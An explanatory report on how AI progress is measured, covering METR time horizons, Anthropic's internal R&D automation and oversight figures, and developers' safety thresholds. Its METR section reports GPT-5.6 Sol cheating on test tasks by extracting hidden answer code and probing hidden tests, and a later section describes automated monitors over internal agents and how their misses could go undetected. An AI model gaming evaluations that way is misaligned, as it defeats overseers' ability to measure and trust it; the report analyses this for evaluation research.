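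A tenfold rise in the horizon may not always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, reanalysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new suite, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour in early 2025. Some of that fast growth may have been easier to achieve than the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth has been exponential.

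### The March 2026 correction

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's software inflated recent models' time horizons. METR (2026) explained later that month that the software penalised steep slopes when it fitted each curve. Statisticians often use such penalties to avoid fitting noise, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. Strong models complete most of the tasks in the suite, so flattening their curves moved the point of 50% success to longer tasks. Without the penalty, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the longest of any model at the time, was 11 hours 59 minutes.

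METR also tested how much other choices mattered. In one test, it changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better. The real model sometimes fails trivial tasks, and the formula can fit these failures only by flattening the whole curve. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply.

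METR also tried leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 came to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes the difference to a handful of tasks about improving the performance of code or models, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. Having seen the public tasks in training could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on them. Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, though the results generally stayed within METR's very wide error bars.

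### Running out of long tasks

These choices matter more when a model can do nearly every task in the suite. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it was building longer tasks because models could already do many of the existing ones. By February, METR (2026) was calling even the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

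In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks "at least" 16 hours long, and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that level, the chart could show that a model was very capable, but not how much more capable it was than the previous one.

In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

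| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five working years. Counting a stolen answer as a success clearly overstates what the model can do, but counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

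METR published its next attempt, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite has tasks that should take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

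This makes the measure more relevant to AI research, where someone has to decide which experiments are worth running. It also makes the results harder to summarize in one curve, because only a person can judge whether an evaluation is useful to METR, while a program can check whether code works.

### What critics say, and how METR replies

The most common complaint is that a 50% success rate is a low standard, since few people would give a job to an AI that fails half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. For the models in the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was more than ten times shorter. The Decoder noted that this 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as for older models, so whether Opus 4.5 set a record depended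 on the success rate used.

METR agrees that a horizon should not be read as the length of task one can delegate. Some work requires success rates of 98% or more. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, almost none of them faulty. It chose 50% because that is easier to estimate. In 2025, it found nearly the same growth at 80%, with horizons doubling every 204 days, compared with 207 days at 50%. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January figures, argued that growth at 80% had since slowed while growth at 50% had not. This is hard to settle because METR found in its own tests that fitting other reasonable curves can as much as double recent models' 80% horizons.

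Another objection is that the tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are tidier than real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and unrealistic. Most of the tasks also involve software. METR accepts much of this. When it applied the method to other fields, it found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

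METR responds that messiness has lowered the time horizon but hasn't slowed its growth. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy ones. This evidence is useful, though even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, which most real work lacks.

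Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also disputes the growth rate. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI to argue that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. He also says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A few months is a short period, and employees may change what they ask of a model as it improves. Still, METR's critics have been asking for data on real work, and this data points to slower progress.

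The human times are the weakest part of the data. In 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in that range. One of the paper's authors, replying to a similar criticism under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. The larger suite has more long tasks, but METR had human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

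A task's measured length also depends on who is timed doing it. METR's testers came to each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would. When METR compared contractors with the people who maintained its code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A model with a 12-hour horizon may therefore be completing tasks that an experienced member of the team would finish in an hour or two.

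Errors in the human times affect the trend much less than they affect individual horizons. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves, and the line on the chart moves down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human times in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a consistent error could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores because many failed for irrelevant reasons, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

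However, an error that grows with task length could change the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR. In a January note, METR raised the related concern that it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because it had to estimate the lengths of most long tasks.

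### From METR's chart to Anthropic's report

Anthropic's June report cited METR's figures, with some of their caveats, to show readers that AI was improving faster. It said that the tasks models can "reliably complete on their own" had been doubling in length roughly every four months. Its examples were four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

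| METR's caveat | In Anthropic's report |
|---|---|
| The headline figure is for 50% success | In a footnote; the main text says "reliably" |
| The error bars are wide | Missing |
| The tasks are mostly about software | Mentioned for Opus 3, then dropped |
| The people timed did not know the project | Missing |
| A horizon is not the time a model spends working | Lost for Mythos Preview |
| The suite cannot measure the strongest models well | Kept |

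The word "reliably" matters most because METR's March figures imply that Opus 4.6 has a horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80% reliability, compared with 12 hours at 50%. Anthropic (in a footnote) and METR both say the trend looks the same at 80%, but that doesn't make a model reliable on 12-hour tasks.

Anthropic also wrote that METR had found that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. METR had estimated the difficulty of the tasks the model could do, measured by how long they take humans, and it explicitly warns on its page against reading a horizon as the time a model can work alone.

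Anthropic's figure for Sonnet 3.7, an hour and a half, doesn't match METR's either. METR's January table gives an estimate of 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106, so Anthropic's figure is within the interval but 50% above the estimate. Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen it to exaggerate recent progress, because a higher starting figure makes the rise to 12 hours smaller. The rise is eightfold in a year, exactly one doubling every four months, when it would have been twelvefold from METR's 60 minutes.

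Journalists have also made errors. The Decoder wrote that METR's test "only covers 14 samples", but the whole suite then had 170 tasks. The figure probably referred only to tasks between one and four hours long. Newsroom America wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, when it showed one every seven months.

Others have quoted the measure more carefully. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported the range of results for Sol and explained that a horizon is not the length of time a model can run continuously. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to estimate when AI could complete tasks that take a person a year. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, notes that its error bands ignore the uncertainty in METR's tasks, and calls the resulting dates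 an extrapolation.

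## How companies measure AI's share in their own research

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what a model can do on test tasks, but not how much of an AI company's own research models do in daily use. Anthropic argued in its June report on AI building itself that people need "direct evidence from within AI companies" to see this, and it published a good deal of its own. Some of its figures come from counting code, some from asking staff, and some from having Claude grade Claude's work. These figures differ a lot in how well they support the claim that AI is speeding up AI research.

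### Counting code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The company's leaders had publicly said 90% or more, but that figure included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers 80% conservative because it can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and because other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

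In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The introduction to the June report gives the same eightfold rise but measures it against 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so a baseline that includes 2025 should give a somewhat smaller ratio.

Claude's real share is probably well above 80%, as Anthropic suggests. If Claude wrote only 80% of eight times as much code, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code than before, since they now mostly direct and review. One employee quoted in the report had not written any for about five months.

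Both figures strongly suggest that Anthropic's engineers no longer type most of their code, but they are a poor measure of how much more the engineers achieve. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad them. But a model can write a long program as easily as a short one, and someone has to maintain whatever it writes. The company's evidence on quality is mainly staff opinion. Many employees thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the following spring, though some disagreed.

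Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. Anthropic benefited from the fixes, but it didn't save four years of an engineer's time, because it probably wouldn't have had anyone spend that long on those errors.

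### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it should have excluded work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

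Such estimates have risen quickly. In an earlier Anthropic survey, engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 1.5 times as productive as before. The Indian Express reported that the average of around 12 from the autumn of 2026 was double what staff had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The upward trend is clear, even though these surveys asked different people different questions and a few enthusiasts can raise an average much more than a median.

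People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI, so the developers couldn't save the easy ones for one condition. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

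The developers in that trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The gap between how fast they thought they worked and how fast they did matters more here. If they thought tasks took 80% of the usual time when the tasks took 119%, they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll to about 2.7. Nobody knows whether the error stays the same as models improve, but a 2.7-fold gain would still be large.

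METR published follow-up results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR didn't trust these estimates much either, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thought the real speed-up was likely larger. Randomised trials become harder to use as a check on self-reports as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

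### Racing against a fixed goal

A company can give each new model the same research task instead of relying on opinions. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

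This test compares models fairly because the goal and the starting code stay the same. The size of the number is much less meaningful, since more wasteful starting code leaves more room for improvement, and Anthropic warns readers not to treat 52 as a speed-up of real training. The human figure shows how far a person gets in a working day, which may be well short of what an expert could do in a month. Someone else has also already done an important part of the research by deciding what to optimise and how to recognise success.

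Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a more open-ended problem from AI safety research: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing power. They came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

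This is stronger evidence that Claude can carry out research than the coding test was, but the contest was uneven. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People had also chosen a problem with a clear score, which most research problems lack and which lets agents try many ideas and keep whatever works. The agents' result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

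### When Claude grades Claude

Anthropic has no correct answers to score its daily work against, so a Claude model reads the record of a working session and judges whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

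In one such session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

Anthropic concluded from these figures, and from a steady fall in how often staff step in, that Claude writes code that works. The success rate supports only the narrower conclusion that people had less need, or less inclination, to correct it. Users who trust Claude more may check its work less closely and so correct it less. Staff may also change what they ask for as they learn what the model is good at, and Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can move the figures in the short term. Even so, a 50-point rise in six months is probably too large for bandwagon enthusiasm or changing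 habits to explain fully.

Anthropic's most ambitious test of Claude's judgement examined whether it could choose a better next step in a research project than the researcher did. The company reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude had worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a step that sent the session off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better.

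The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. By April, the figure had risen to 64% with Mythos Preview.

At every moment Anthropic selected for this comparison, the researcher had made a poor choice, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude has overtaken Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic says that the comparison is not like-for-like. When it ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the judge simply favours Claude, and it shows that the models were usually worse than a researcher who was on the right track.

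The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful, since all the models were tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Anthropic calls the rise an early signal, which seems about right.

### Why personal gains shrink

Suppose that the staff are right and AI makes much of their work four times as fast. The company as a whole still won't move four times as fast, for the same reason that the researcher in the earlier example gained only 1.8-fold from coding ten times as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also cites, puts this into a formula. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

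overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

If AI makes half of a job four times as fast, that half takes 0.125 of the job's original time instead of 0.5. The other half still takes 0.5, so the whole job takes 0.625 of the original time, which makes it 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would be only twice as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
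|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

The last column shows why it is important to track what AI can't yet do. Raising the share of work that AI helps with from 50% to 90% increases overall speed far more than making the first half instant. Each bottleneck also becomes more important once the others are gone. In the example above, the work that AI doesn't help with grows from half of the total time to 80%. This has happened at Anthropic, where engineers produced so much code that reviewing it became a new bottleneck, and staff came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue.

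Anthropic uses the same reasoning to argue that AI research could speed up a great deal even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems. It estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, research would be 20 times as fast. But experiments also take computing time, and having a model write the code doesn't in itself reduce that time. If a company's researchers spend days waiting for training runs, the share of the work that AI can't speed up is likely to be much bigger than 5%.

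If we treat METR's estimate of 1.9 for the company as a speed-up of this simple kind, Amdahl's law can also reconcile it with the staff's figure of 12, provided that staff work makes up about 52% of the process. However, 1.9 is also consistent with staff being only three times as fast, if their work makes up 71%. We therefore can't confirm the personal figure from the company-wide one. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

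The law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but researchers can change the list. If coding takes almost no time, they can run ten cheap tests of an idea before one expensive experiment, and may then need fewer expensive experiments. The true gain could therefore be larger than the table shows.

### The R&D Automation Index

On 17 September, five days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Anthropic proposed three measures that every leading AI company could publish: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what the public knows.

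For the first measure, Anthropic built a prototype it calls the R&D Automation Index, using the scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is the American government's database of what people in each occupation do. Epoch AI wanted something similar for AI research because forecasters want to know how close AI is to doing that research itself, but they mostly extend trends in things that are easy to measure.

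The scale runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top levels and gives the results for August 2026. The shares below are based on those results.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Works fully autonomously, from finding the problem to putting the solution into use | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
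| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than this, down to nothing at AL0 | Under 10% |

In February, the share at AL4 had been below 1%. This is a large change for six months, but thresholds can exaggerate change. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the models would have moved all of them to AL4 at once. The full distribution across levels in both months would show how much of the rise came from this effect.

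Anthropic made the ratings by having its own models examine internal work records, including Slack messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists. The records could also bias the result, because an agent logs every step it takes, while a researcher who works out the right experiment on a walk may leave only one line in a chat. A model that sees only the records could easily give the agent too much credit.

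The word "leads" can also be misunderstood. In ordinary English, the person who leads a project decides its direction. At AL4, a person still writes the prompt and supervises, while Claude does most of the work in between. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) kept the word in quotation marks in its headline. Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) replaced it with "drives" and added that Claude "also" collaborates on about 90% of the work. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the 90% already includes the 26%.

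The index also does not convert into a speed-up. If the 26% took no human time and nothing else had changed, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.35 times. If everything at AL3 and above took no time, the speed-up would be more than tenfold. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but that range is too wide to be of much use. If Anthropic keeps the method the same, the index can show how quickly people are giving up the hands-on part of the work and whether anything reaches AL5.

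### Watching the agents and the computers

Anthropic's second measure concerns oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, Mint reported. The monitor examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automatic review, and people look at about 50 of those.

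Business Today adds that the second system flags one or two records in every thousand, which implies that the agents produce between 50 and 100 million records a week and that people see about one in a million. Human oversight therefore depends almost entirely on whether the automatic systems pick the right 50 records.

A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses much of their misbehavior, and the published figures don't show which. To find out, a company would have to tell some agents to misbehave and count how many the monitor caught.

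The third measure is computing power. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. Ghaffary reported these figures as 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources going to "safety monitoring", but the percentages leave out computing power used to serve customers, and safety work includes research as well as monitoring.

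Anthropic calls the shares conservative and notes that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research depends more on experts than on computing power. A single week is also a small sample, and one large training run could lower the safety share while it lasted. Large runs may also explain why the share is higher for AI-led research, if Anthropic doesn't count them as AI-led.

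Despite these limits, this may prove the most useful of the three. In a passage Wheatley quotes, Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. To check whether Claude "leads" a task, an outsider has to trust someone's reading of a chat log. Chips and electricity are easier to measure, so a future agreement to slow down could use them.

### What other developers report

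On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

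Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour agent tasks OpenAI counted as successes had needed a person to intervene. Anthropic's judge counts a session as a success only if the user didn't have to correct the agent, so it might have counted many of the same sessions as failures. OpenAI's success rates are therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's 76%.

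The two companies' main claims also differ in subject, since OpenAI's is about what its system can do and Anthropic's index is about how much of the actual work its models do. A company could have a very capable system and still give it little work, or use a weaker one for nearly everything.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's published figure that AI generates 50% of the company's new code, compared with 80% at Anthropic. Google's engineers maintain search, maps, email and other products in very large, old codebases, and most of them don't do AI research. The difference between the companies could come from the type of software, the way each one attributes lines or the quality of their models, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

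The Chinese developer MiniMax said in March 2026 that its M2.7 model could handle 30% to 50% of the workflow of its reinforcement-learning researchers, who train models by rewarding good results. This measure is closer to Anthropic's index than to a share of code, and it has the same difficulty, since the percentage depends on how the company divides the work and how much each part counts.

### What researchers have asked companies to publish

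Researchers had called for better figures before Anthropic's posts. In January 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop. CSET found the existing evidence insufficient to forecast how far AI would automate AI research, and complained that access to companies' internal indicators depended on what the companies chose to release.

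In March, Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed 14 measures to track how much of the research AI does, whether it speeds up safety work as much as other work, and whether people can still oversee the process. They recommend using the measures together because each has weaknesses. For example, if companies gave AI a bigger part in important decisions while finding more defects in its work, the combination would be more worrying than either trend alone.

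Anthropic's headline figures from June and September cover five of the 14, some of them only in part.

| Proposed measure | Closest headline figure from Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | The training-code test, from 3 to 52 times as fast |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Two researchers against a group of agents, on one problem |
| Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches | None |
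| Tests for misaligned behaviour | None in these posts; system cards report such tests |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result | None |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | The poll of 130 employees |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | None |
| How researchers divide their time | None |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of oversight | None |
| Attempts by AI to subvert the research | Blocked actions, without a breakdown by cause |
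| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | None |
| How computing power is divided | The safety share, for one week |
| Computing's share of research spending | None |
| What AI may do without human approval | None |

Some of the gaps are in measures that would be fairly easy to report. Chan and colleagues consider headcount and computing's share of spending relatively straightforward, since companies mostly have the data already. Both would be informative. A company that was replacing researchers with AI should eventually spend more on computing relative to salaries, and measuring that doesn't require a model to grade anything. The test with deliberate sabotage is harder because it needs a safe copy of the company's research environment, but it would provide information that the figure of one blocked action in 47,000 lacks.

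Commercial secrecy is a more likely reason. Competitors can learn about a company's plans from its spending and staffing figures, and a high rate of misbehaving agents would embarrass the company. Chan and colleagues accept that companies won't publish everything. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive measures, possibly releasing only industry-wide totals. In the meantime, they suggest that outside groups estimate headcount and computing power use from public sources.

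## When a test result becomes a declared risk

Measurements of AI progress matter most when a company must act on them. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out when this should happen by tying levels of capability to safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. In a post about the February 2026 rewrite of its framework, Anthropic described the original idea as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would need stronger protections if a model exceeded a certain level of capability.

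### From a danger to a safeguard

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold addresses the danger that AI could help someone use known chemical or biological weapons in a catastrophic attack they couldn't have carried out alone. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them.

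Nobody can test this directly, so testers use safer substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods. Staff weigh the results and draft an assessment. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Once a model meets the threshold, Anthropic has to maintain protections that include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model.

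A well-chosen safeguard may still not work in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then raised its earlier risk rating for this category.

### How the levels compare

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for each danger, High and Critical. A High capability makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and a Critical capability opens a new one. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The earlier safeguards are needed because people who steal the model, or the model itself, could do damage before it is released.

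Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it. It sets the alert thresholds for its tests somewhat below these levels, so that it has time to prepare. Karnofsky (2024) noted in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that the company called its framework exploratory when it released it in 2024, and expected to change it.

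| Company and level | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
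| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helping people with basic training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replacing the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with effects as bad as COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replacing the company's whole research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind, cyber (September 2025 version) | Helping attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
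| Google DeepMind, AI research (September 2025 version) | Speeding up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, or fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI |

These levels differ between developers. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a Claude model as good at hacking as OpenAI's best would not trigger a similar declaration. Anthropic can still restrict such a model by other means. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research.

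The companies also define dangerous acceleration differently. In its first framework in 2023, OpenAI warned that a burst of self-improvement "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In the 2025 version, one sign of a Critical level of self-improvement is developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

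### Why "cannot rule out" is enough

As with Anthropic's automated research tasks, failing a test for a dangerous ability can rule the danger out, but passing doesn't confirm it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators think a new model has a one-in-five chance of being above a threshold. Every model above the threshold would pass their test, but so would 60% of the models below it. A fail would therefore rule out the danger, while a pass would raise the chance that the model is above the threshold only to 29%. If models improve so much that 95% of those below the threshold pass too, a pass raises the chance only to 21%. The test can then rarely rule out the danger, because almost every model passes, even though a pass is little evidence that a model is dangerous.

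A company in this position can wait for better tests or act as if the model had crossed the threshold. The case for acting is that missing safeguards could contribute to many deaths, while unnecessary ones cost money and annoy customers whose harmless requests the model refuses.

Anthropic first activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger set of protections, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic announced that it had ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4, but it could not rule out a need for ASL-3.

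OpenAI's declared risk level for cyberattacks rose from High to Critical in about seven months. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this area, as a precaution, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026. It claimed only that it couldn't show the model was below the threshold, not that the model could automate serious attacks.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Such a pause is to be expected under a framework that requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra was Critical, it would have kept developing the model with weaker protections.

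On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. This was a stronger claim than in August, when OpenAI had reported only doubt about whether the model reached that level. The level describes what the model can do, not how likely an attack is once safeguards are in place. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers. Under the framework, a Critical rating does not mean that a model is too dangerous to release, but the safety of this release depends on how well those restrictions work.

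### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's automated-research threshold is harder to apply than the others because a company can meet it even if no single model can do anything new. The first of the policy's two routes to the threshold is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this.

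The second route is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling that it observes or expects. A doubling means "as much progress in one year" as two years would bring at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, companies normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain a year. Doubling that rate would fit two years of gains into one, which is 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain.

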